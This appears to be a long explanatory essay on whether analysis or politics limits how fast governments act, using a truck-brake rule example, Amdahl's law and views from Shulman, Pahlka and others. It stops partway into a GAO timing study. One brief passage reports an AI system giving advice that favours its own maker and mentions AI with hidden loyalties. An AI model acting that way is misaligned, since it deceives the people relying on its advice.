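# Whether Cognitive Labor Is the Binding Constraint on How Fast Governments Can Act

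## What it means for analysis to be what slows a government down

Before a government acts, officials collect evidence, estimate costs, draft legal text, read objections and advise the people in charge. AI systems can now do a growing part of this cognitive labor. If it became very fast and cheap, would governments act much sooner? Those who answer yes treat cognitive labor as the binding constraint, meaning the one that would shorten the whole process most if it were relaxed and everything else stayed the same. Those who answer no say that governments mostly wait for agreement and for leaders willing to take the blame, which better analysis does not supply.

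Whether analysis is what slows a government down matters more if technology is about to speed up. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which forecasts a century of technical progress in a decade, opens with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The faster pace matters only because people and their institutions are hard to speed up along with everything else. Forethought therefore adds a second version, in which the same technology arrives at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

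If technical change speeds up tenfold and a government keeps its old pace, a regulation that takes four years would arrive after what used to be forty years of change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records disagreement among experts over how far AI will speed up AI research, and describes the uncertainty as an extreme planning challenge for policymakers.

### One rule from start to finish

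Textbooks describe policymaking as a cycle of stages. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) gives a typical list: identifying a need, setting an agenda and working out alternatives, adopting a measure, implementing it, and evaluating the result. The waiting involved is easier to see in a single case than in a list like this.

Suppose crash reports suggest that a common type of truck brake fails in hard frost, and the US Department of Transportation considers requiring a different design. The example is invented, but the steps the department would take are described in the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) and in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025), from Harvard's environmental and energy law program (EELP).

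The crash reports may sit in a database for years before anyone proposes a rule. Sometimes Congress orders an agency to act and sets a schedule. More often, according to the Office of the Federal Register, the agency reviews its responsibilities and picks its priorities, influenced by accidents, new data, petitions, lawsuits and presidential directives. At this stage, a senior official has to choose the brake problem over others.

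The next stage is analysis. Engineers test the brakes, perhaps through a whole winter. If the rule is "significant", which usually means that it raises a novel legal or policy question or has an expected economic effect of $100 million or more, the department must estimate costs and benefits and consider alternatives. It may also have to study the effect on small businesses and state governments. Lawyers draft the proposed text and a preamble setting out the legal authority, data and reasoning. Except for any wait for cold weather, this stage takes as long as people need to think and write.

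The draft of a significant rule next goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews such rules before publication. OIRA circulates it to other agencies within ten days and generally finishes within 90. Part of that time goes to reading the draft and part to settling objections, which the heads of other agencies can submit in writing.

Publishing the proposal begins notice and comment, the public part of the procedure, in which anyone may respond and the agency must answer the significant points. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum comment period, but a standing executive order recommends at least 60 days, and complex proposals can stay open for 180 or more. Truck makers and road-safety groups use the time to prepare their submissions, while the department waits for the period to end.

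After the deadline, the department's staff return to intellectual work, reading the comments and writing replies. A careless reply can delay the rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution rule because it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to address an objection properly. And if the comments lead the department to a rule that nobody could have anticipated from the proposal, it must issue a new proposal.

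Bargaining goes on alongside all of this. The truck makers want a later deadline, a senator calls, and another department has a stake because it owns many trucks. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, gives a real example. The Pentagon is responsible for some of the worst hazardous waste sites in the country, and it tends to resist rules that would make cleaning them up more expensive.

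OIRA then reviews the rule a second time, for up to 90 days. After publication, a major rule normally can't take effect for at least 60 days, and Congress can use that time to pass a resolution striking it down. If opponents sue, the department waits for judges to rule. Finally, inspectors need guidance and manufacturers need time to retool, so trucks with safe brakes reach the road some time after the government has formally decided to require them.

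### Labor, consent, will and legitimacy

Cognitive labor covers research, analysis, forecasting, drafting, reviewing and advising, whether people or machines do it. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) divides policymaking into four functions that closely fit this description: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesizing it and drafting policies. It also treats policymakers' attention as a scarce resource amid an oversupply of information. More analysis therefore does not necessarily make a government faster, because ministers have limited time to read it.

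*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) lists rulemaking tasks that language models might do well, including reviewing legal and policy literature, stating competing views, testing a proposal against objections, drafting, and sorting and summarizing comments. If analysis is what slows rulemaking down, these tasks take up much of the time before the proposal and between the comment deadline and the final text.

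Lack of consent, political will or legitimacy can also hold the rule up. Consent is the agreement of everyone who can block a decision, either formally or in practice. For the brake rule, that means OIRA and any department or industry with enough influence to stop it. Political will is the readiness of those with authority to spend effort on a particular decision and take blame for it. A transportation secretary can have a complete and persuasive analysis and still prefer not to fight the trucking industry in an election year. Legitimacy is acceptance by those governed that the right people made the decision in the right way. A comment period contributes to it even if the comments don't change the rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties the legitimacy of government agencies' decisions to legality, reasoned decisions, transparency, participation and review, and concludes that accuracy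 is necessary but not sufficient.

These causes of delay overlap, which is one reason it is hard to say how much each contributes. A good cost estimate can win over a doubtful reviewer, and an official who lacks the will to act can ask for another study, which makes a lack of will look like a lack of analysis. Legal Planet sorts the causes into technical difficulty, procedure and politics, but its author knew of no hard evidence on how much each adds to the roughly two and a half years that a major rule takes.

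Calendar time runs from the start of a decision to its finish, while working time is the part during which someone is working on it. Agile Pain Relief's *Will AI Make the Federal Government More Efficient or Just More Busy?* describes Canadian departments in which an approved piece of work needed 15 to 20 days of effort and spent another 75 to 90 days waiting for managers' decisions. This is a consultant's anecdote and can't support a general estimate, but in an office like that, a machine that did all the work instantly would cut calendar time by less than a fifth.

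### How to test for a binding constraint

The practice of setting priorities by finding a binding constraint comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to the habit of giving poor countries long lists of reforms. A government has limited political capital, and fixing a defect that isn't currently holding growth back achieves little, even if the defect is real. They proposed finding the one constraint whose removal would have the largest direct effect on growth.

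Hausmann and colleagues' comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows how to identify a binding constraint. Both countries saved and invested little, but the evidence suggested that a lack of savings was the obstacle only in Brazil. Interest rates there were very high, the country had borrowed abroad to its limit, and growth picked up whenever foreign money became easier to get. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region. It also received large remittances from emigrants, which should have raised investment if savings were scarce. Instead, domestic saving fell by almost as much as remittances grew, and investment did not rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that investors in El Salvador lacked projects worth funding.

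The test for government is likewise to relax one factor, hold the others fixed, and see whether the total time falls. If an agency doubles its analysts and its rules come out no sooner, analysis was not what slowed it down. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, writes that treating the wrong problem can produce only a small response and can also cause unintended harm.

*Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) sets out three signals of a binding constraint besides the effect of relaxing it, and these can also be applied to government. If analysis is scarce, agencies should be willing to pay heavily for it. They should also try to get around the shortage, for instance by hiring consultants. And decisions that need hardly any analysis should move faster than those that need a lot. If simple but contested decisions take as long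 as complicated ones, analysis is a poor explanation for the delay. None of the four signals is fully reliable for government, where the law fixes salary scales and the secretary's approval has no market price.

Santos and Hani stress that a factor is binding only relative to the others, so an agency could be badly short of analysts and still be waiting mainly for something else. The binding constraint also changes over time. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until its weak institutions, tolerable at first, became the obstacle and a banking crisis followed. A government that solved its shortage of analysis would likewise run into another constraint.

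### The arithmetic of speeding up one part

The gain from speeding up one part of a process depends on how much of the total time that part takes. In the 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Amdahl made this point about computers that split their work among many processors. About 40% of the instructions in typical programs were for housekeeping that seemed to have to run sequentially. Amdahl argued that effort spent speeding up the rest was wasted unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much.

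The rule now known as Amdahl's law puts this in a formula. Take the critical path of a process, the chain of steps that sets the total time because each must wait for the one before. If a share p of that path becomes s times faster and the remainder does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI in chip design. In its example, one stage takes 20% of the total time, and a tool that makes that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235. An infinitely fast tool would raise that factor to 1.25.

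Suppose 48 months pass between the decision to look into the brake rule and the day it takes effect, and analysis and drafting take 20 of those months. These round numbers are hypothetical and illustrate the calculation.

| Change | Analysis and drafting (months) | Everything else (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 28 | 48 | 1 |
| Analysis twice as fast | 10 | 28 | 38 | 1.3 |
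| Analysis ten times as fast | 2 | 28 | 30 | 1.6 |
| Analysis instant | 0 | 28 | 28 | 1.7 |
| Everything else twice as fast | 20 | 14 | 34 | 1.4 |
| Both ten times as fast | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 10 |

Saving 18 months on a safety rule is a large benefit, but it is far from a tenfold speedup. To keep up with a tenfold acceleration, the department would have to finish in 4.8 months, so even with instant analysis, everything else would have to fit within that time. A 60-day comment period and a 60-day wait before the rule takes effect add up to four months. If both OIRA reviews take their usual limit of 90 days, the total is ten months, not counting any time for negotiation.

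Removing the binding constraint can still yield only a modest gain. Suppose the other 28 months in the example divide into 10 of bargaining, 8 of waiting for the department's leaders, 6 at OIRA and 4 of fixed legal waits. Analysis, at 20 months, is then the largest item, and making it instant would shorten the process more than removing any other. But the process would still be only 1.7 times faster, and bargaining would become the new constraint. For instant analysis to make the process ten times faster, analysis would have to take up 90% of the critical path, or about 43 of the 48 months.

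The value of s is as doubtful as the value of p. Ascher argues that staff must check what a model produces, and that their capacity to do so should limit how much agencies use such tools. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a rule fits one court decision, but confirming that it fits every relevant precedent may take as long as doing the research. If 5 of the 20 months of analysis are review that people must still do at their own pace, making the other 15 ten times faster brings the total to 34.5 months, and the overall speed-up drops from 1.6 to 1.4.

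### Deciding sooner and deciding more

The speed of each decision differs from throughput, the number of decisions a government completes in a period. A department with abundant analysis might work on thirty rules at once instead of ten. Each rule would still take 30 months, so a person waiting for the brake rule would notice only the modest improvement.

Computer scientists had this argument in the 1980s. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported that a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories had achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on three practical problems, far more than Amdahl's formula seemed to allow. He explained that people who get a more powerful computer usually run a bigger problem on it, with a finer grid or more time steps, and take about as long as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same point to AI agents, which people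 can use to take on more routine problems in the same time.

Higher throughput would help a government when a new technology calls for many decisions at once. But agencies might also use the extra capacity to make each analysis bigger. If the department kept its 48-month timetable and did ten times as much analysis within it, it would complete work that would formerly have taken 228 months. By Gustafson's measure, that is a speed-up of 4.75, but the brake rule would come out no sooner. Some scholars of administrative law have long complained that judges demand ever more detailed analysis and explanation, and an agency that fears a lawsuit has a strong incentive to supply it.

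### Where the formula misleads

Amdahl's law assumes that steps follow one another, but real work often overlaps, as *Between Spark and Silicon* acknowledges for its own example. The brake engineers can go on testing while the department's leaders sound out the industry. If those talks take longer than the testing, faster testing saves no time, and the formula overstates the gain. Making analysis faster and easier can also create new overlap. A department able to draft four full versions of the rule during the bargaining could have the right one ready on the day the bargaining ended, instead of starting to write then. The gain would then be larger than a calculation from the old timetable would suggest.

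A second difficulty is that some of the time that appears to be spent on approval is spent waiting for scarce staff. If the brake rule spends 90 days at OIRA, the reviewers may be withholding agreement, or they may not have opened the file. Faster reading helps only in the second case, but there it can help a great deal. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with files arriving at random, the average number of months a file spends in an office is one divided by the difference between how many files the office can clear in a month and how many arrive. An office that can clear ten and receives nine keeps each file for a month on average. Doubling its capacity cuts the average to about three days, whereas Amdahl's law would give at most a halving for work that became twice as fast.

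In the same model, if faster drafting elsewhere raises arrivals from 9 a month to 9.9 and the reviewing office does not speed up, the average stay grows from one month to ten. Agile Pain Relief likewise argues that speeding up someone who is not the bottleneck most likely makes the logjam worse.

Finally, the formula takes the list of steps as given, but governments can remove steps. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes federal software teams that must implement and verify about three hundred security controls, many of them meaningless for their project, which adds months and sometimes years. Permission to skip the irrelevant controls would help such a team more than doing the paperwork faster.

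Rulemaking also has shortcuts. An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". EELP cites a congressional audit of rules that agencies issued between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal, which found that agencies claimed good cause for 77% of the major ones. But courts read the exception narrowly, and an agency that relies on it without a real emergency risks having the rule struck down. For routine matters, an agency can publish a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date with no separate proposal. This saves months, but if someone files a substantive objection in time, the agency must withdraw the rule and can revive it only through the ordinary procedure.

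## The argument that AI can speed up government, and the replies

How much of a government's critical path consists of cognitive labor is a question of fact, but most people who write about AI and government have had to answer it by argument. Some optimists argue that governments wait mainly for analysis. Others make the bolder claim that good enough advice would create the political will that is now missing.

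### Technology speeds up and people do not

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they expect AI's contribution to keep growing at least 25-fold a year once it equals the human contribution. Progress would be fast but uneven, with larger gains in mathematics and computer science, which depend mostly on reasoning, than in drug development, which has to wait for experiments.

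Government falls mostly on the slow side of what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration." They think superintelligent advisers might help significantly, but that human brain speed and institutional schedules would still limit how fast decisions are made. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily shorten that by much. Terms of office last for years, and finding a new leader can take months or longer. Decision-makers will also need background knowledge that they may not be able to pick up once the acceleration has begun.

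Forethought illustrates the danger with a remark by Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis. He believed that if the president's advisers had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course. The remark can support either side. The advisers spent part of the crisis on work that an AI system might have finished in minutes, such as estimating what an air strike would destroy, but they also spent time changing their minds and waiting for Moscow to respond.

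The argument's two premises are that technology will accelerate and that human judgment and institutional schedules will accelerate less. The conclusion is that governments will decide worse or too late unless they prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the first premise with growth rates. They support the second with plausible examples but no measurements. One example is that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. If that habit persists, a better adviser may change little.

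A later proposal by MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, tries to slow AI development and speed up governments' response to it. Once AI passed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. Other countries could send delegates to draft treaties if they verifiably paused too, and advanced AI would be available to help the delegates deliberate. Even with the pause, they would have to work at a pace that treaty negotiations rarely reach.

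### Advice that leaders trust

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, makes a much stronger case for speed in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Politicians, officials, journalists and voters do mostly cognitive work, the kind of work that AI will change most.
2. AI systems will become very good at forecasting and advising, and people will be able to verify that the advice is honest.
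3. Governments often fail to act because leaders misjudge their own interests, officials fear blame, nobody at the top can see where a process is stuck, or there are too few trusted people to carry a decision out.
4. Honest and capable AI advice would help with each of these problems, so governments would act sooner and better.

The truck-brake rule shows how this might work. An adviser with an excellent record could tell the transportation secretary how many crashes to expect before the next election and how voters would react. The secretary might learn that acting early was politically safer. If the rule turned out badly, the secretary could point to advice that everyone knew to be the best available, while a secretary who had ignored it would look worse. The adviser could also find the office where the draft had stalled and recommend a change of rules or personnel. A secretary without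 enough trusted experts to follow the rule through every office could use AI systems instead.

Shulman's case includes the familiar argument that AI could make up for a shortage of staff. The rest of his case is more ambitious, because he treats weak political will as partly a lack of knowledge. If he is right, AI could also shorten some of the delays that look political.

### The pandemic as an example

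Shulman tests the idea on COVID-19, which he thinks did more than $10 trillion of damage. Governments knew that another pandemic was likely, and he reckons that spending even $100 billion a year to prevent one would have been worthwhile. Better surveillance might then have identified the new virus when the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan.

Local officials there may have had reason to play the outbreak down, since a panic could have hurt their careers. Shulman imagines both national leaders and local officials having AI advisers. The national leaders' advisers would work out what was happening from mixed reports and warn how much an epidemic could damage the party. Local officials could tell the truth and protect themselves by showing that they had followed an honest adviser.

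In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched its own test while keeping others from testing. Shulman thinks an adviser that the president trusted could have predicted how this would affect his chances of reelection, and given him a reason to overrule the agency.

The same adviser would have pushed for vaccines sooner. Operation Warp Speed, the US program that paid for mass production in advance, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. Politicians had reason to fear the embarrassment of paying for a vaccine that failed. He also thinks that challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have brought vaccines forward by months. The AI adviser would have warned the president about the obstacles, including disputes over which version of the virus to use and committees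 that broke for the weekend instead of deciding three days earlier.

Some of this is about making better choices, such as spending more on prevention, and has little to do with speed. Where time was lost, the cause was often something other than a lack of analysis. In Wuhan, by Shulman's account, it was a lack of candor. Nobody had both the authority and the will to overrule the CDC, and the challenge trials lacked permission. His example therefore depends heavily on the claim that advice can persuade people in authority. It also benefits from hindsight, since a real adviser would have had to be right early in 2020, and leaders would have had to recognize that it was right.

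### Power, distrust and the other side's advisers

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, raised several objections, including that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however intelligent the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already forecast better than others, so skill must make some difference. For example, the people who best understood the new vaccines were more likely to expect that these vaccines could arrive much faster than earlier ones.

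Wiblin also doubted that people would trust an AI adviser even if its record was excellent. Shulman answered that leaders don't need to convince everyone, and that a president can act on the advice of a system that political allies have built or audited. In the longer run, he expects conservatives and progressives to train their own systems for accuracy and find that they give the same answers, much as scientists of different religions agree on the age of the dinosaurs.

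The first part of this reply weakens another part of Shulman's case. A leader can act on advice that the public distrusts, but advice protects a leader from blame only if voters, journalists and opponents also accept it as honest. This wider trust is harder to establish. Shulman's own example is asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, its maker, and getting an answer that favors the company. He said in 2024 that it was still very difficult to be sure that an AI system from another company or country had no hidden loyalties.

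Wiblin's deepest objection was that politics is about power. Before the 2020 election, some Democrats were skeptical of a rapid vaccine that might have helped President Trump, and Wiblin suggested they would have asked their own advisers how to slow it down. Shulman thought many people would find such sabotage appalling if they could see it, and that it works mainly when voters blame the wrong party. He argued that if even 5% of voters used honest AI to work out who was responsible, and voted accordingly, politicians would have a strong reason not to try it.

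This deals with obstruction that depends on deceiving voters, but not with obstruction by people who would really lose from a decision. The truck makers who oppose the brake rule because it costs them money are right about their interests, and an accurate adviser would help them fight it. Such an adviser might also tell the secretary that the rule's costs will come before the election and its benefits after it. Whether AI could help opponents strike a deal is a separate question.

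Even Shulman doesn't expect AI to remove every institutional limit. He suggested that countries might need more frequent elections if technology accelerated tenfold or a hundredfold, but said this would meet great inertia and resistance. Wiblin noted that it would probably require a constitutional amendment in the United States.

### Tools that agencies don't use

An AI adviser can't speed up a government office that isn't allowed to use it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is falling behind private companies in using AI, and expects the gap to widen. Much government work resembles work that companies have already automated or made more productive with AI. But agencies have few technical experts, old computer systems, scattered data, complicated purchasing rules and heavy legal requirements. Employees who try something new take a risk and get little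 reward if it succeeds.

An agency that always uses technology that is two years old falls further behind in capability whenever progress speeds up. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, may be especially hard to introduce in government. Companies that adopt early also gain money and experience that help them adopt the next system.

Vaintrob warns that hurried agencies might deploy unreliable systems or give outsiders a way to influence public decisions, so she does not recommend adopting everything as fast as possible. But she also worries that slow adoption now makes these problems more likely later, because a crisis could force agencies to automate quickly with little testing or in-house expertise. Her proposals include simpler purchasing, better data systems, more technical staff, security work, and emergency teams of experts who could join the government at short notice.

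She also says that adoption is only one influence on how well a government responds, along with poor judgment, polarization, selfishness and short-term incentives. Her argument therefore gives a reason to expect some gain from AI, but it doesn't show that cognitive labor is the binding constraint.

Slow adoption makes it harder to test the claim that AI can speed up government. If an agency buys an AI system and still takes as long to make decisions, an optimist can reply that the staff hardly used it. That may be true, but slow adoption is also a government delay, caused in part by purchasing rules and fear of blame. A fair test has to look at offices where staff actually use the tools for work that once took up much of the timetable.

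### Rules, signatures and political will

Jennifer Pahlka helped set up the US Digital Service, a White House team that works on government technology. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Pahlka (2024) explains how reasonable laws become slow procedures. A law may leave room for judgment, but each office down the hierarchy adds more specific instructions, and cautious officials treat guidance as a strict requirement. The people doing the work are left with little discretion. One of her examples is the three hundred security controls that federal software teams have to implement.

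Another is the hiring of Jack Cable. In 2017, the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer couldn't see how the programming tools on his résumé matched the job description and rejected him in the first round. When the team objected, Cable was told to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after more and more senior officials intervened.

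An AI system could easily have explained the résumé. But Pahlka argues that the hiring process exists to protect the final choice from criticism by keeping judgment out, and an officer who relied on the explanation would have been using judgment. In a process like that, better information doesn't help until the rules let the officer use it.

Even a simple government website needs signatures from several layers of managers, most of whom lack the expertise to tell which security controls matter. Any of them can stop the launch, and each is safer insisting on every control. Shulman's adviser looks most useful in cases like this, where managers both lack knowledge and fear blame. But it would save time only if the agency agreed in advance that following its advice was a defense against blame, and a senior official would have to take responsibility for that agreement.

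When unemployment insurance claims surged in New Jersey during the pandemic, legislators called in the state's labor commissioner, Rob Asaro-Angelo, to explain the backlog. Pahlka told Fortune (2025) that he brought boxes containing 7,119 pages of active regulations and said that nobody could scale up a program under that many rules. Her own list of what would speed up government has four items, none of which is faster analysis: the power to hire and fire the right people, less procedure, investment in digital and data systems, and a closer link between making policy and carrying it out.

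Reading and reconciling 7,119 pages is nevertheless cognitive labor. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, host Jordan Schneider suggested that the job would take people tens of thousands of hours and that AI could do 95% of it. Pahlka agreed that the new tools would make it much easier. But she said of AI's role in reform, "It can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed." She called the political system the binding constraint.

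She added a qualification that brings her closer to the optimists, which is that nobody has really tested politicians' will to simplify the program because nobody has shown them what a simpler version would look like. If drafting takes much less work, reformers can put a complete alternative in front of a legislature and find out who objects. Analysis would then come first, and politicians might turn out to be more willing than they seemed.

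People would still object. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that every bad rule has a constituency, often because somebody's business depends on it. Legislators may also agree on detailed rules because they disagree about the goal. One may want a health program to keep people out of emergency rooms, and another to keep costs down. Schneider guessed that reformers could remove about 80% of the clutter before reaching real ideological disputes. Pahlka would not give a percentage and said that even the easier part had defenders.

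Some delays are intentional. Pahlka believes work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, are designed to make the system work badly so that fewer people receive benefits. Speeding up the paperwork would defeat that purpose, so supporters of the requirements would probably resist it. She also thinks slow implementation weakens political will. Voters often feel the effects of a policy two administrations later, so they can't reward or punish the people who made it.

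Pahlka's evidence comes from long experience, but she chose many of her cases because they went badly. They show that procedure can stop work that is otherwise ready, but not how much of the government's total delay it causes. She also sees some use for AI where agencies handle many individual cases. In testimony to a Senate committee, Pahlka (2024) pointed to backlogs of benefit applications, tax matters and permits. She warned that poorly used AI could make things worse, but argued that the present system was often not worth protecting. In the food stamp program, for instance, one in six eligibility decisions was substantively wrong.

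### Whether the limits give way over time

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks the same question about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that is waiting for something other than ideas gains little from more intelligence. Amodei lists five limits on how much intelligence can help: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics.

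Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, includes governments among the human constraints. Many social structures are inefficient or harmful, he writes, but they are hard to change while respecting the law and people's habits. He thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators. He therefore accepts that much more intelligence would at first run into limits, some of which governments impose.

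Unlike the skeptics, Amodei expects that in the longer run intelligence will find ways around many of the limits, for example by improving the clinical trial system or helping to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. But going around a slow government does not speed it up. A company that moves its trial to another country gets an answer sooner, while the regulator at home takes as long as before. Going around a government also helps little when only one authority can make the decision, as with a national safety standard for trucks.

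In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast society is transformed will depend more on human and organizational change. The claim builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed the world but are still normal technologies in the essay's sense.

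Kapoor and colleagues criticize people who assume that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, and they link to Amodei's essay as an example of such predictions. This is somewhat unfair to Amodei, whose framework treats human constraints as a separate category. They also criticize people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. Faster drug discovery won't bring cures quickly if clinical trials still take years, but the next question should be whether trials can be made faster. Similarly, when a rule has a 60-day comment period, we should ask whether the agency could hear from the same people in less time.

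Both sides accept that institutions will limit the early gains and that institutions can change. Amodei expects more intelligence to bring about much of that change. Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on deliberate reform, which governments themselves have to agree on.

A more radical proposal would replace much of the bureaucracy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, describes a 2025 paper in which Bullock and colleagues imagine a single AI system that handles an agency's tasks in parallel at inhuman speed. Bullock and colleagues accept that such a state might be harder to understand and more dangerous to liberty. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials constantly choose between goals that have no common measure, rather than just carrying out a finished plan. During the Second World War, for example, the War Production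 Board had to balance military needs against civilian ones, and no calculation could settle how much of one to give up for the other.

The reply shows why someone with authority has to make such choices, but not that the choices have to be slow. A minister can settle a difficult trade-off in an afternoon if the options are clear and nobody else can block the decision. Farrell and Shalizi's point explains delay only if the government also needs the agreement of several people who weigh the goals differently.

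### Slowness that does some work

Some political theorists argue that democratic decisions need a certain amount of time, whereas most of the arguments so far treat delay as a problem. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), William Scheuerman connects the separation of powers with differences in speed, since legislatures deliberate slowly while executives can act at once. He argues that when the economy and technology accelerate, power tends to shift toward the executive because the legislature can't keep up. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration*, argues that citizens need time to form and reconcile their opinions, and need more of it as society becomes more diverse. Politics therefore falls behind markets and technology as they speed up.

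If this is right, cutting some of the time would weaken the decision. The trucking companies and safety groups need time to hear about the brake rule, consult their members and decide what they think. AI could write their comments in a minute, but comments that the groups hadn't thought through would add little to the rule's legitimacy. Skipping the comment period might also lead the next government to reverse the rule.

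In *The 30-Day problem*, Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, discusses a January 2026 Pentagon directive requiring the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow accepts that authoritarian governments can deploy technology faster because they don't need parliamentary debate or judicial review, but she argues that they also miss mistakes. For example, China's COVID-tracking apps wrongly confined large numbers of people, who had no effective way to challenge the result. She credits the long debate over the European Union's AI Act with producing rules on bias, transparency and accountability.

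These examples make the case plausible but don't prove it. A law can be thorough because its drafters spent years on it, but it can also take years because they disagreed about matters that had little to do with its quality. Some waiting also has no democratic value, since nobody gets a chance to take part while a file sits unread on a desk.

Enow herself argues that governments can have both speed and democracy. Elected representatives could set broad limits in advance and let a standing body of experts make quick decisions within them, subject to audit. Legislators would then go through the slow process of reaching agreement once for many decisions. This would raise throughput and could make each later decision much faster, provided the new cases fell within the limits the legislature had approved.

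The opposite approach is to strengthen the person at the top. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball observed that instructions get distorted as they pass through layers of management, whereas thousands of AI agents could obey an order at once. He noted that the technology was arriving while Republicans were promoting the theory that the president has complete control over the executive branch. Removing the layers could save time, but it would also remove officials who might have noticed that an order was mistaken or illegal.

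### What each view predicts

The papers do not set out a common test, but their arguments lead to different expectations about the evidence. Procedure is worth separating from consent and will because an agency can often simplify its own approvals without persuading its political opponents.

| Evidence | If cognitive labor binds | If procedure binds | If consent or political will binds |
|---|---|---|---|
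| Records of delay | Working time fills most of the critical path, and technically difficult decisions take longest | Files spend most of their time in queues, approvals and fixed waits, even when nobody objects | Contested decisions take longest, and finished analyses wait for leaders or negotiations |
| Changes in staffing | Agencies that gain analysts decide sooner, and those that lose them slow down | Extra analysts help little unless they also clear the approval queue | Extra analysts speed up routine decisions but not contested ones |
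| Emergencies | Governments speed up by adding experts or accepting less analysis | Governments speed up when they waive or overlap steps | Governments speed up when leaders and opponents agree that they must act |
| AI in agencies | Total time falls along with the time spent on analysis | Tasks get faster, but work piles up at the next approval | Individual cases move faster, while disputed policies take about as long as before |

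Each kind of evidence has a weakness. An agency that hires more people may assign some of them to approvals, so a faster decision wouldn't prove that research and drafting were the problem. An emergency can bring money, staff, agreement and waivers at once. Separating their effects requires checking the order of events and whether the government already had a usable analysis before it acted.

If Shulman is right, leaders who receive advice they trust should also act earlier on contested matters, especially when the advice shows that delay would hurt them. A tool that only summarizes public comments doesn't test this, even if agencies use it widely. Better evidence for the argument would be leaders changing course after a credible forecast while the law, the staff and the balance of political forces stayed the same. If leaders regularly had such forecasts, believed them and still waited, that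 would count against it.

How long a test runs also matters. Amodei's view is compatible with small gains at first and larger ones later, as people use AI to change the procedures themselves. Kapoor and colleagues would expect the larger gains to follow changes in organizations more closely than releases of better models. If two agencies adopt the same system and only one also simplifies its approvals, the difference in how long they take would show how much of the gain came from the reform.

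## Where the time goes in making rules and granting permits

When an agency makes a rule or approves a project, it usually records when it started and when it decided. Researchers have used these dates to measure how long tens of thousands of decisions took, and some have also asked officials what caused the delays.

### Seven years for a safety standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety rules for most US workplaces. Between 1981 and 2010 it issued 58 significant standards, on hazards from benzene to scaffolding. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, timed all of them from OSHA's first public notice to the final rule. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years, with an average of seven years and nine months. That average leaves out unfinished standards,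 such as a rule on silica dust that OSHA had been working on since 1997.

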